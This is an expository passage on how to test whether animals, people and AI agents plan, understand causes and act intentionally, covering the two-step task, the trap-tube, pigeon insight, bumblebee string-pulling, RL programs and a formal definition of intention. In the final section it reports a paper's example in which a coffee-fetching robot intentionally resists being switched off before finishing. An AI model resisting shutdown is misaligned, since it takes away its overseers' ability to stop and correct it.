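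Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed how an agent that does not plan can produce this signature. They first pointed out that planning brings little benefit in the original task. When they tuned simulated agents to maximize reward, the planner got a reward on 55.7% of trials, a model-free agent on 55.8%, and an agent choosing at random on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds no advantage to planning in that task. People who have had the rules explained may plan anyway, but an animal has little reason to.

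Akam and colleagues therefore simplified the task. They made common transitions occur 80% of the time and removed the second choice. One of the two states gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, until the two probabilities swapped. The planner now earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%. But the model-free agent, which ignored transitions, now also showed the signature of planning.

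The model-free agent's false signature is a statistical effect. An agent with a strong preference for A or B is usually right, and will probably make the same choice next time whatever happens. In this version of the task, 80% of right choices lead to either a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one, compared with only 20% of wrong choices. A planner repeats its choice after these two outcomes. The model-free agent also repeats its choice more often after them, but only because it already had a strong preference. When Akam and colleagues allowed for the tendency to repeat right choices, the false signature disappeared, while the planner's signature shrank by about a third.

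### Habits with a richer description of the situation

Akam and colleagues also found a problem that better statistics do not solve. A model-free agent may represent situations differently from the experimenter. They built an agent that distinguishes four situations by where the last trial ended and whether it was rewarded. The agent learns from reward alone whether A or B is better in each situation. With enough practice, it chooses A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and B otherwise.

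This fixed response gives the same four choices as planning (last column of the table). It is a habit in the strict sense, because the agent does not work out where A or B will take it, and its stored values do not change when the good state becomes the bad one. It also earns more reward than the ordinary model-free agent. In the simplified task, the last outcome correctly identifies the better choice four times out of five, so the agent can expect a reward on about 61% of trials between swaps. An animal trained for thousands of trials would have both the opportunity and the incentive to learn this response.

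The tester can detect this agent by checking whether trials before the last one affect its choices. A planner's choice reflects many earlier trials, with the influence of each fading gradually, whereas the four responses depend only on the last trial. Akam and colleagues' other alternative is harder to detect. This agent uses all its past outcomes to estimate which state is currently the good one, then chooses the action it associates with that estimate. Its choices reflect earlier trials much as a planner's do, and it earns about as much reward. The researchers could still distinguish the planner from this agent by fitting a model of each to the data, but only because they knew which candidates to compare.

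A better remedy is to change the transitions too. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. A reward in *a* then no longer means that A is the right choice in the long run, so the four fixed responses stop working. A planner can adapt by relearning which choice leads where.

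People seem to cope with such changes at least partly by planning. In *Flexibility to contingency changes distinguishes habitual and goal-directed strategies in humans*, participants faced frequently changing transitions and mixed planning with habit. Their reliance on planning grew over the first two blocks of trials, a shift the paper calls "anti-habitization", and those who relied on it more earned more. If the transitions were fixed, the same improvement could mean people were acquiring a richer habit. Changing transitions make this less likely, though a person might still learn a rule for the changes.

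### A network that learns to behave like a planner

In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues reported a neural network that behaved like a planner on the two-step task, even though they had trained it with a model-free method. The network was recurrent, so it could adapt from one trial to the next even with its weights frozen. Training rewards such a network for good choices over many runs of trials, and it can get more reward if its activity tracks recent events.

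The test is about how an agent chooses, and a model-free training method can produce an agent that does not choose in a model-free way. This result would be a false positive if the test were meant to identify the training method. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, cite Wang's network as a demonstration that "genuinely model-based computations" can arise in recurrent networks. Their group overlaps with Wang's, so this is not an independent assessment.

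The signature alone does not justify that description. A recurrent network can learn the four fixed responses, or it can learn to estimate which state is good and act on that estimate, and its training rewards either solution. The result does show that the network had learned to use the structure of the task, which is more than an ordinary habit of repeating rewarded actions, but it does not show whether the network had learned to plan. To test for planning, a tester could freeze the weights, change a link in a way that never occurred in training, and let the network observe the change without making the first choice. A correct first choice afterwards would be good evidence of learned planning. Researchers can also look for planning inside a network.

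### An agent with a built-in tendency towards habit

Moskovitz and colleagues built an agent from two recurrent networks to find out why brains might have both habits and more flexible control. One network, the control policy, chooses the actions. The other, the default policy, learns to imitate it but pays a penalty for complexity, so it picks up only the simplest and most frequent patterns. The control policy in turn pays a penalty for departing from the default. Roughly, the whole agent tries to maximize

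expected reward − weight × (complexity of the default + difference between the two policies).

An action that earns reward for long enough becomes part of the default policy, and the control policy then incurs a penalty for doing anything else.

To test this, the researchers gave the agent a choice between pressing a lever and a "leisure" option. Pressing had a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, and leisure always earned 0.1. They trained the agent for between 100 and 2,000 trials, then changed the task for another 750 trials. In the omission version, pressing no longer earned anything, while leisure earned either 0.1 or 1.1, with equal probability. In the version they call contingency degradation, pressing also earned nothing, but leisure still earned 0.1.

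Moskovitz and colleagues report that, in the degradation version, the longer the agent had trained, the more it kept pressing after the change. They compare this with the effect of long training on animals. Removing the default policy weakened the effect, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum reduces inflexibility in animals.

However, their second version stops rewarding presses and adds no free rewards, which makes it closer to extinction than to contingency degradation as psychologists define it. In contingency degradation, half the time a press would still earn a bonus of 1, and leisure would earn the same bonus just as often. The agent would then have to notice that pressing had become unnecessary, whereas in the simulation it only had to notice that pressing was no longer rewarded. The omission version does add free rewards, but a press still earns nothing.

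The agent also kept learning throughout the 750 trials, and the researchers measured its pressing at the end, so their result reflects how quickly it relearned. Both networks learned this task without a model of it, and after short training the agent could become flexible just by updating its policy. In animal studies, researchers often take a loss of flexibility after long training to mean that habit has replaced goal-directed control. The simulation shows that the same loss can occur in an agent that may never have been goal-directed.

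The default policy also makes the agent more likely to keep pressing because it has pressed before. In a separate task with two options and drifting chances of reward, the full agent tended to repeat its earlier choices whether or not they had been rewarded, as rats do, while an agent trained only to earn reward did not. Persistence after a change may therefore come from how often the agent has performed the action rather than from an outdated stored value.

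With suitable settings, the agent behaved on the two-step task as the theory suggests. Its control policy showed the signature of planning, and its default policy showed the model-free pattern. But most of the 54 combinations of settings that Moskovitz and colleagues tried produced mixtures. They acknowledge in the journal version that the clean division needed "carefully-chosen" settings and that either pattern can appear in either network. The transitions in their task also changed, but a signal showed the agent which set was in force. A richer habit could therefore still explain the behavior, because eight fixed responses, one for each combination of the signal and the last outcome, would be enough.

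### Choosing the changes

The tests rule out more explanations when combined. Each entry below assumes that the agent learned about the change further along the route and that the tester scored the agent's first choice afterwards.

| Kind of learner | Rewards swapped | Links changed | Signature in the two-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values of actions | Chooses wrongly | Chooses wrongly | Absent, if the analysis allows for right choices |
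| Stored predictions of states | Chooses rightly | Chooses wrongly | Present |
| Fixed responses to past outcomes | Chooses rightly only if it has practised such swaps | Chooses rightly only if it has practised such changes | Present |
| Planning from a model | Chooses rightly | Chooses rightly | Present |

A right choice after a reward swap rules out stored action values, and a right choice after a change of links also rules out stored predictions. The tester should use both tests, because an agent that fails only the second has a specific limitation, while one that fails both may not have been paying attention. The two-step task adds little, because it rules out the simplest model-free learner, which the reward swap also rules out. Its many trials also let the agent build up fixed responses.

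Those responses are the hardest to exclude, because an agent can learn one for any kind of change it meets often enough. The tester therefore has to use a kind of change that the agent has never met. This is possible with a program whose training the tester controls, but much harder with people, who have already learned, for example, that a familiar door can lead somewhere new. The need for an unfamiliar change also limits how often the tester can use the same agent, because the agent learns from each test.

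An agent can also get the right answer by replaying its memories between the lesson and the test, using what it learned about the doors to correct its stored values for room 1 before it has to choose. Momennejad and colleagues include this among the ways people might supplement stored predictions. Freezing a program's weights as soon as the lesson ends would prevent it. But an agent that replays its memories this way has to know which room leads to which and has planned before the test, so it would be misleading to count its success as a habit.

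## Testing whether the agent knows why the means works

An agent that leaves the cloth alone once it is tired of the toy, and adapts when a link in its route changes, knows what pulling leads to and wants the result. But it may not know why pulling works. Testers check this with a transfer test, which changes a learned task so that habit and causal understanding would lead to different actions.

One way to build such a test is to change the task's mechanism but keep its look. The tester could hang the toy from a thin thread so that it barely touches the cloth. The scene looks almost the same, but the cloth will now slide out from under the toy when pulled. The tester could also keep the mechanism and change the look, for example by putting the toy on a yellow tray instead of a blue cloth.

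| Version | Does pulling work? | Agent that responds to the familiar sight | Agent that understands support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy resting on the blue cloth | Yes | Pulls | Pulls |
| Toy hanging over the blue cloth | No | Pulls | Leaves the cloth alone |
| Toy resting on the yellow tray | Yes | May not pull | Pulls |
| Toy hanging over the yellow tray | No | May not pull | Leaves the tray alone |

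Neither change is enough on its own. An agent that ignores the cloth under the hanging toy may be wary of the thread, and an agent that pulls the tray may be generalizing from the cloth, because habits spread to things that look similar. Getting all four versions right is harder to explain by wariness or habit, because wariness would stop the agent from pulling the tray, and generalizing would make it pull when the toy is hanging. The agent must also be able to see the thread, since otherwise even perfect understanding would give it no reason to act differently.

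Povinelli and Henley (2020) object to this whole approach. They argue that researchers assume a new task is similar enough to earlier ones for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough that the animal has to reason about hidden causes, and that no principle sets that balance. The objection is fair for any single task that a researcher has simply judged to be new. It is weaker when the tester names a simpler rule in advance and picks a version of the task in which that rule gives the wrong answer. Even then, the animal could be following another rule that nobody has thought of, which has happened repeatedly with the trap-tube.

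### The trap-tube

The trap-tube is a transparent tube with a hole halfway along it that leads into a small trap. Food lies on one side of the hole, and the animal has to push it out with a stick. The food comes out if the animal inserts the stick at the end farther from the food, but falls into the trap if the animal uses the nearer end.

Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994, *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*) gave this task to four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. After 140 trials each, three were still performing at chance. The fourth, Rb, reached 95% over its last 60 trials, but it could have done so by always putting the stick in at the end farther from the food. When the experimenters moved the trap off centre, so that following this rule could push the food into it, Rb succeeded in only 20% of trials.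 A monkey choosing ends at random would have succeeded about half the time, so a score this far below chance is good evidence that Rb was following the rule.

The experimenters also turned the tube upside down, so that the trap was on top and harmless, but Rb kept avoiding it. In a later study, the chimpanzee Megan, the only one in its group to master the tube, put the stick in at the far end on 39 of 40 trials with the harmless trap. Researchers took this as a sign that the animals did not understand what the trap did.

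An animal that keeps avoiding the trap after the tube is turned over may still understand how the trap works. When the trap is on top, the food comes out whichever end the animal chooses, so it has no reason to drop its old habit. Avoiding a hole is also sensible for anyone who is not quite sure that it is harmless. When researchers showed adults a drawing of a table with a harmless hole on one side, 15 out of 19 chose to rake the food in on the other side and only two chose the side with the hole, though presumably they all understood how holes work. If an animal does stop avoiding the trap, that is not much more informative, because it may simply be treating the upturned tube as a new task.

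Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found that two chimpanzees that mastered the ordinary tube also did well when the trap was off centre. One made a single mistake, on its first attempt, and the other made three in 30 trials. This rules out the distance rule, at least once the trap had moved, and the researchers favoured causal understanding as the explanation. But *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* points out that the chimpanzees could have followed a different rule of always pushing the food away from the trap. That rule gives the right answer whenever the trap works, so no arrangement of a single working trap can distinguish it from causal understanding.

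A tube with two traps can test whether an animal knows why its action works. One trap catches the food, and the other looks similar but is harmless. The animal loses the food if it pushes the wrong way, and it can't choose the right way just by avoiding traps, because there is one on each side. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving Performance of Pet Dogs* describes a version for animals that don't use sticks, in which dogs tilt the tube by handles and the food rolls out or into the trap.

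An animal can still learn over many trials what the working trap looks like. Amanda Seed and colleagues gave eight rooks a two-trap tube in 2006, so they followed it with versions that contained only the two kinds of trap the birds had learned were safe. They changed the rest of the tube so that one of these traps now lost the food. Most of the rooks had learned the original task, but only one kept choosing correctly. In another variation, the ends of the tube are blocked and the food can leave only through a hole in the bottom. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (Wenke, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) reports that a small number of chimpanzees and crows solved this version. They would have failed if they had followed a rule to keep food away from holes, so these few animals provide the strongest evidence of knowing what holes and barriers do.

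The failures are harder to interpret, because an animal may understand traps but have trouble with the stick. Mulcahy and Call suspected that primates find it especially hard to push food away from themselves, so they let ten apes rake it towards themselves instead. *Validity of Cognitive Tests* reports that apes did better on this version. In *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, apes that moved food through a maze with a finger did better than apes that used a tool, perhaps because the tool users had to track the tool's position relative to the food as well as the food's position relative to the traps. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* notes that a parrot's preference for one side can hide what it understands. Before attributing a failure to missing knowledge, a tester should show that the animal can handle the same tool without a trap.

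Even if an animal succeeds consistently, people can still dispute whether it understands why the means works. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (2011) notes that natural selection may have prepared animals to attend to the visible features that usually go with a function. An animal that relies on such features would behave very much as if it understood the physics. Researchers could try to distinguish this from understanding by using objects that evolution never prepared the animal for, but the more of these it copes with, the less there is left to dispute.

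### The pigeon and the banana

In 1917, Wolfgang Köhler reported that a chimpanzee had jumped several times at a hanging banana without reaching it, paced about, then suddenly pushed a box nearly underneath it and jumped from the box. Köhler called this insight. In *'Insight' in the pigeon* (1984), Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues asked how much of this behavior came from earlier learning. Pigeons normally neither push boxes nor climb on them to reach things, so the experimenters could control everything the birds knew about pushing boxes or climbing on them.

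They taught each bird the two skills separately. In one kind of session, the bird earned grain by pushing a small box towards a green spot, which the experimenters kept moving. Pushing the box when the spot was absent earned nothing. In the other, the bird learned to climb onto the box, now fixed to the floor, and peck a small imitation banana overhead. They also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it. No bird earned grain by pushing the box when the banana was there.

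Then the experimenters hung the banana out of reach, with the loose box elsewhere in the cage and no green spot. The first three birds stretched towards the banana, looked back and forth between it and the box, and then rather suddenly began to push the box towards it. They checked the banana's position as they pushed, stopped in the right place, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana. People who watched the films readily attributed human thoughts to the birds.

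The performance depended on what the birds had been trained to do. Two that had learned to climb but not to push never pushed the box. Two that had learned to push, but not towards a target, pushed it all over the cage, and one of them happened to get it under the banana after more than 14 minutes. Another bird had both skills but had never learned that jumping was useless. Like Köhler's chimpanzee, it first tried to reach the banana directly, jumping and flying at it for several minutes before it fetched the box.

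Epstein and colleagues explain the last steps by automatic chaining, in which one act creates the situation that triggers the next. Pushing brings the box under the banana, and the sight of the box there triggers climbing and pecking, as it did in training. This fits the definition of a coordinated habit exactly, although the bird had never performed the sequence before. In a follow-up study, *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (1987), Epstein put the box behind a door. A pigeon that had separately learned to open doors, push, climb and peck combined all four behaviors.

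Chaining doesn't explain why the birds pushed the box towards the banana, and Epstein and colleagues say the reason was unclear. Birds that had learned to push the box towards the spot but had not learned to peck the banana did not push the box towards the banana. They did so after learning to peck the banana, so its link with food mattered. These results don't show whether the bird pushes the box to the banana in order to climb on the box, or pushes things towards whatever has recently been associated with food.

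### Two boxes, one of them useless

Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, separated these possibilities by adding a second box. They first repeated the original experiment with a black dot in place of the green spot. One of their two birds failed its first test, pushing the box for the full 20 minutes and often past the banana. It had always received food the moment the box touched the dot, so it may have learned only to push until food appeared. The experimenters then gave it periods without the dot, when pushing earned no food, and delayed its food until two seconds after the box reached the dot. In the next test, it reached the banana in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer.

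Both birds also solved the problem with a red box that they had stood on but never pushed, though one took about eight minutes and the other about ten. Cook and Fowler note that this could mean the birds had some idea of what a box is for. It could equally mean that they generalized pushing from the similar plain box.

For the critical test, the experimenters built two blue boxes of the same size. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and blunt metal points sticking out of it so that a pigeon could not stand on it. The birds learned to push both boxes to the dot and earned food equally for each. A bird that pushes a box in order to climb on it should ignore the one with the funnel, while a bird that pushes because pushing boxes has earned it food should push both.

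| Bird and test, in order | Time to reach the banana | Flat box: distance moved (moves towards the banana) | Funnel box: distance moved (moves towards the banana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, one plain box | 166 s | – | – |
| 1A, two boxes | Never | 108 cm (53%) | 138 cm (73%) |
| 1A, two boxes again | Never | 335 cm (48%) | 237 cm (69%) |
| 3L, two boxes | 214 s | 597 cm (53%) | Moved early, then mostly ignored |
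| 3L, two boxes again | 262 s | 183 cm (75%) | 302 cm (55%) |
| 3L, flat box only | 24 s | 45 cm (92%) | – |
| 3L, two boxes, third time | 57 s | 103 cm (55%) | 64 cm (69%) |

Bird 1A, which had pushed the flat box fairly directly to the banana in the earlier experiment, now moved both boxes about and never reached the banana. It moved the useless funnel box towards the banana more consistently than the useful flat one. Bird 3L eventually reached the banana every time, but it pushed far less directly than when it had only the flat box. In its first test, it mostly ignored the funnel box, which Cook and Fowler admit would have counted as means-end understanding by the standard they had set beforehand. In the second test, it spent most of the first two minutes on the funnel box, so a tester who had stopped after one trial would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

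Bird 3L could tell the boxes apart. When the experimenters later gave food only for pushing the funnel box, it learned to push only that one within a session. But it did not use the difference to decide which box would help it reach the banana.

This result rests on only two birds, plus a third that hardly touched either box. The birds had learned to stand on plain or red boxes but not on the flat blue one, so they had to judge from its appearance that it would hold them. Cook and Fowler accept that practice in standing on the flat box might have changed the result, but argue that the need for such practice is part of what they are trying to show. Having two boxes may also have distracted the birds, and a test with two flat boxes would show how much. A test with only the funnel box would be even more direct, because a pigeon that pushed it neatly under the banana could hardly have been planning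 to climb on it.

Even so, this is the clearest case of a coordinated habit that looks like insight. The experimenters had trained the birds in both halves of the habit and saw the birds combine them into a new, apparently purposeful sequence. They then found that the birds chose the means without regard to what made it work.

### Pulling strings without seeing the food move

Many birds will pull up a string with food tied to its end, and observers once took this as insight as well. But each pull brings the food visibly closer, and *Animal Cognition* (2013) raises the possibility that this immediate feedback, rather than planning, keeps the bird pulling. One way to check is to prevent the bird from seeing the food move.

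New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild, but Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate ...* that crows that had never pulled strings before could not solve a task with one connected and one broken string unless they could see the food approach. No crow significantly preferred the connected string. A bird that understood the connection would not need to watch the food move, though it might give up if nothing seemed to happen. Its choice of string is therefore better evidence of understanding than how long it keeps pulling.

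Wen and colleagues gave bumblebees a similar choice. An artificial flower with sugar water lay under a transparent table, and a bee could pull the flower out by a string. In the tests, one flower had a string attached and another had a string with a gap.

| Training | Test | Bees choosing the connected string first | Preference over the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower without a string | Straight strings | 10 of 21 | None |
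| White string | Straight strings, the broken one off to the side | 13 of 18 | Connected (76%) |
| White string | Straight strings, the broken one pointing at its flower | 17 of 18 | Connected (79%) |
| Green string | Straight strings of another colour | 7 of 10 | Connected (61%) |
| Blue string | Straight strings of another colour | 14 of 16 | Connected |
| String hidden under the table | Straight strings | 10 of 15 | Connected (82%) |
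| String hidden under and behind the table | Straight strings | 5 of 10 | Broken |
| White string | Connected string coiled | 11 of 20 | None |
| White string | Both strings coiled | 10 of 19 | None |

The trained bees still preferred the connected string when the colour was new, but not when the string was coiled, although a coiled string still connects. Their success with the new colour may therefore not mean that they knew what a string does. Bees that had never seen the string joined to the flower in training also showed no preference for the connected string. Like the others, these bees had pulled strings and got sugar water, so they had as much experience of pulling as a means. But they lacked a remembered image of a flower with a line attached, which Wen and colleagues call a "lollipop shape". They conclude that bees compare what they see with a remembered image that has led to reward.

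The coiled-string results are the weaker half of this evidence, because a bee may not be able to see that a coil is continuous. Infants faced with several strings may have a similar problem. The results from bees that never saw the lollipop shape are more convincing, but there were only ten of these bees, and image matching does not explain why they went on to pull the broken string more often than chance. They also hesitated for about nine minutes before their first choice, so the unfamiliar scene may have unsettled them.

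Most of these preferences come from many choices by each bee, and the first choices alone are often too few to be conclusive. Still, the bees seem to have learned little during the test from seeing that a broken string does not move the flower. When the connected string was coiled, they showed no preference even over about 20 choices each.

Some researchers measure causal understanding with only one string. In *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023) gave wild grey mouse lemurs several tasks, including pulling a cable tie with banana at the far end. They scored causal understanding by how quickly the animal got the banana, with a limit of 20 minutes. But a successful pull brings the banana whether or not the lemur understands why. A strong, hungry or bold animal will be quick, and one with a well-practised pulling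 habit will be quicker than one that first inspects how the banana is attached. The scores were fairly repeatable in the 14 lemurs tested twice, but this shows only that speed is a stable trait, not that it measures understanding. Adding a second cable tie, with banana lying just beyond its end, would have tested whether the lemurs chose the tie that was attached to the food.

### Which actions are unnecessary?

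A tester can also check whether the agent skips actions that wouldn't help. Jacobson and Hopper (2019), in *Hardly habitual*, gave six chimpanzees and seven gorillas a clear upright tube with straws above and below a reward. Only the straws below held the reward up, so an animal that understood this should ignore those above. A later study with monkeys, *Fairly flexible*, reports that 11 of the 13 apes removed only the straws below the reward on their first trial, compared with seven of the 23 monkeys. Nearly all the monkeys got the reward, so a count of successes would not have shown this difference.

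Attraction to the food can't easily explain this result, since the straw just above the reward is about as close to it as the one just below. The apes may have had experience with things falling when a support is removed, but that is one way to learn what supports do. Jacobson and Hopper also suggest that captive primates often stick to old methods because they don't understand the apparatus. If so, a failure to change may come from a lack of causal knowledge as well as from habit, and such failures should be less common when the mechanism is clear.

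In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement by New Caledonian Crows*, Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) tested crows that dropped stones into a tube of water to raise floating food. The birds preferred tubes of water to tubes of sand, sinking objects to floating ones, and solid objects to hollow ones. They failed when they had to take the width of the tube into account and when they used a U-shaped apparatus with counter-intuitive causal cues.

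This second failure is also evidence against the idea that the crows only learned which tube had given food. Such a learner should have managed the U-shaped apparatus about as well as the others. Perhaps the crows failed because they had expectations about what stones do to water and could not set them aside, or because they relied on seeing the food rise in the tube where the stone went in. Taylor (2020) reviews the wider evidence and finds growing support for the view that New Caledonian crows do not reason about causes they can't observe.

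### Turning an observation into an action

If an agent understands a cause, it should be able to use that cause in a way it has never tried. Suppose it sees an object fall onto a platform and then sees food come out of a machine. An agent that thinks the object's arrival released the food can pick up the object and put it on the platform. An agent that has only learned to expect food after seeing an object fall will wait for the next one. Neither agent has been rewarded for putting the object there before, so habit cannot explain success.

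In 2014, Taylor and colleagues compared New Caledonian crows and 24-month-old children on a task of this kind. After observing such a connection, the children produced a new action to cause the effect. The crows did not, although they are far better toolmakers than two-year-olds. The researchers concluded that skill with tools does not by itself bring the ability to create a causal intervention.

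The comparison is valuable because subjects must produce a new action, not only choose between familiar ones. It favours children in one respect, since they live among people who constantly show them how things work, and they may expect an adult's apparatus to do something when touched. A crow's failure is also ambiguous, as usual, because the crow may not see the connection, or may see it but not think of acting on it. Still, two years is about the age when children begin to pass devaluation tests, which also require combining two things learned separately.

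### Programs in a trap-tube

In 2019, Wenke and colleagues built a simple computer version of the trap-tube on a grid of 12 by 12 coloured cells. The program saw the whole grid and could move, or grasp a tool and move with it. To earn a reward of 1, it had to use the tool to get at an object inside a tube within 50 steps.

The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimization, a common model-free method. This alone failed in all five runs because random moves almost never reached the reward. They then added a curiosity module, which gives the program extra reward for reaching situations that it predicts badly. With this module, the program solved the basic task in all five runs, after about 102,000 episodes on average. But it failed every changed version, except when a random change reproduced the original. This is unsurprising because it had practised on one fixed layout, where memorizing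 a sequence of moves was enough.

In a second experiment, they trained programs on changing versions from the start. Some changes affected the layout, some the colours of the objects, and some made the tool look like another object, such as the trap. The table shows how many test versions the curiosity-driven programs solved at the point in training where they did best overall.

| What differed from the basic task | Solved |
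|---|---|
| Layout | 2% |
| Colours | 0% |
| Appearance of the tool swapped | 40% |
| Layout and colours | 0% |
| Layout and swapped appearance | 30% |
| Colours and swapped appearance | 33% |
| All three | 24% |

A program that knew what the tool did should do at least as well on tasks with fewer changes. But these programs solved about a quarter of the versions with all three changes and none of those with only a new layout and new colours. They had trained on all three changes together, so they may have learned features of those particular combinations. The 40% score for swapped appearances is less impressive than it looks, because the tool could be swapped with itself, which changes nothing.

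All of these changes alter the task's appearance or layout but not how the tool works. They correspond to the yellow tray, and the tests included no equivalent of the hanging toy. A program that had passed them all would have shown that it could still recognize the tool after such changes, but not that it would notice when the tool stopped working. Theorems link success across enough changes of mechanism to having a causal model. The programs were small even for 2019, so the results matter mainly as an early use of the logic behind the trap-tube test.

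Later comparisons used a richer simulated world, the Animal-AI Environment, whose tasks come from experiments with animals. In 2022, Voudouris and colleagues reported that children aged six to ten beat the programs they tested on most of the harder tasks, such as finding hidden objects. Both groups did poorly on the tool-use tasks. Children use tools every day, so the controls or the display may have caused their difficulty, and a program's failure on the same tasks is weak evidence about what the program understands.

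### A robot that tries out imaginary tools

*Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that uses causal experiments to choose a robot's tools. The robot arm can already pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick. When the stick is missing, it has to pick a substitute from objects such as a walking cane, a crowbar and a selfie stick.

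First, a vision-language model suggests features of the stick that may matter, such as its length or the angle of its blade. The system then makes altered copies of the stick in a physics simulator, changing one feature at a time, and has a simulated robot try to pull the puck with each copy. A feature counts as causal if changing it alters whether the pull succeeds. These simulated changes are interventions in the sense introduced earlier. Finally, the system estimates the same features for each real object and picks one whose values fall within the range that worked in simulation.

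In the pulling simulations, the length and diameter of the shaft, the length and angle of the blade, and the stick's mass made a clear difference, while the blade's width and thickness hardly mattered. The researchers tested the choices on three real tasks. Each method was allowed as many guesses as there were suitable tools, and the figures give the share of those tools it found.

| Task | Causal experiments | ChatGPT-5.2 from a picture | DINOv3, matching by appearance | Full models of every object |
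|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a puck | 90% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Scooping sweets | 40% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Choosing a step to reach a shelf | 67% | 0% | Not tested | 100% |

The robot's choices depend on the properties that make a tool work, so it can reject a crowbar that has the right shape but is too heavy to lift. Another visual method, which predicts what objects are good for, also scored 67% on the step, so familiar categories are sometimes enough. The comparison with ChatGPT-5.2 is also uneven, because the robot could lift a crowbar to measure its weight, which a picture doesn't show. Giving the model the objects' shapes as well did not help, but it still could not try anything out. Its low scores are therefore clearer evidence of the value of experimenting than of what the model understands.

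The scooping results also depended heavily on the simulator. Even with complete models of the objects, the agent found only half the suitable tools. In the real world, a toy shoe bent and a metal spoon balanced differently than in simulation.

The robot predicts when a means will fail and what would work instead, which is one thing causal understanding should allow. But it did not learn to do this. The researchers wrote the procedure of changing one feature at a time, and the simulator already included the physics. A pigeon that rejected the box with the funnel would have worked out for itself which property mattered. The robot can test only the properties that the vision-language model proposes. In some early runs, the model left out the tool's mass, and the robot cannot discover through simulation that weight matters until someone or something suggests testing it.

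## Defining intention so that it can be tested

A tester can study an agent's reasons by guaranteeing one result of an action at a time and seeing whether the agent still acts, much as the robot that tries out imaginary tools changes one feature at a time to see whether a pull still works. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intention on this idea. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for it, provided the other action were certain to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still want to start it if something else were going to destroy the car. He therefore intended to get the money but not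 to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would do both.

### Guaranteeing the toy

Suppose an agent values the toy on the cloth at 10 and the effort of pulling at −1. Pulling yields 10 − 1 = 9 and waiting yields 0, so the agent pulls. If an adult will hand over the toy whatever the agent does, pulling still yields 9 but waiting yields 10, so an agent that was pulling to get the toy should now wait. Pulling also makes the cloth rustle. If instead a loudspeaker will play the same rustle anyway, waiting still yields 0 and the agent should pull as before, so the noise was only a side effect.

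| What is certain to happen anyway | Pulling yields | Waiting yields | Agent that pulls for the toy | Coordinated habit, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 | Pulls | Pulls |
| The toy arrives | 9 | 10 | Waits | Pulls |
| The cloth rustles | 9 | 0 | Pulls | Pulls |
| A motor slides the cloth | 9 | 10 | Waits | Pulls |

The motor brings the toy along with the cloth, so the agent can save its effort. By the definition, the agent therefore intended to move the cloth as well as to get the toy, even if it has no interest in the cloth itself. Ward and colleagues want this result because someone who intends an end also intends the necessary steps towards it. In their example, a robot that has to fetch coffee intentionally gets the beans, runs the espresso machine and resists being switched off before it has finished.

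Contingency degradation also makes pulling unnecessary, but the agent has to discover this from experience, whereas the definition concerns what the agent would do if it already knew. Like Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, the definition requires both a desire and a belief, but the belief does not have to be true. An agent that pulls the cloth when the toy lies beside it, expecting the toy to come, still intends to get the toy. An animal that pushes its food into the trap may have intended to get the food.

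### The formal statement

Ward and colleagues state the definition using a structural causal influence model, which is a diagram of the variables in a situation, with arrows from causes to effects and a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. The variables include the agent's decision, its utilities (numbers for how good the result is for the agent) and others, such as whether the toy arrives. A *setting* fixes everything that the model leaves to chance. Here, the model represents the world as the agent believes it to be.

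An agent that follows a policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in a setting *e* if:

1. there is a set of variables Y that includes O, with a set of settings for each variable in Y, and *e* belongs to the settings for every variable in O;
2. the agent could have followed another policy π̂, from a chosen reference set, such that

   expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y fixed,

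   where "fixed" means that each variable in Y takes, in its own settings, the value it would have had under π;
3. no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

In the cloth example, π is pulling, π̂ is waiting, and Y contains only the toy's arrival. With the arrival fixed, the inequality is 9 ≤ 10, which is true. With nothing fixed, it is 9 ≤ 0, which is false.

The settings matter when the toy sometimes arrives without the agent's action. If the adult hands over the toy in half the trials and the agent can't tell which, pulling yields 9 and waiting yields 5 on average, so the agent pulls. Guaranteeing the toy's arrival only in the trials without help raises the value of waiting to 10, which is enough to make waiting better than pulling. By the third condition, the agent intentionally gets the toy only in those trials, since in the others the toy would have come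 anyway.

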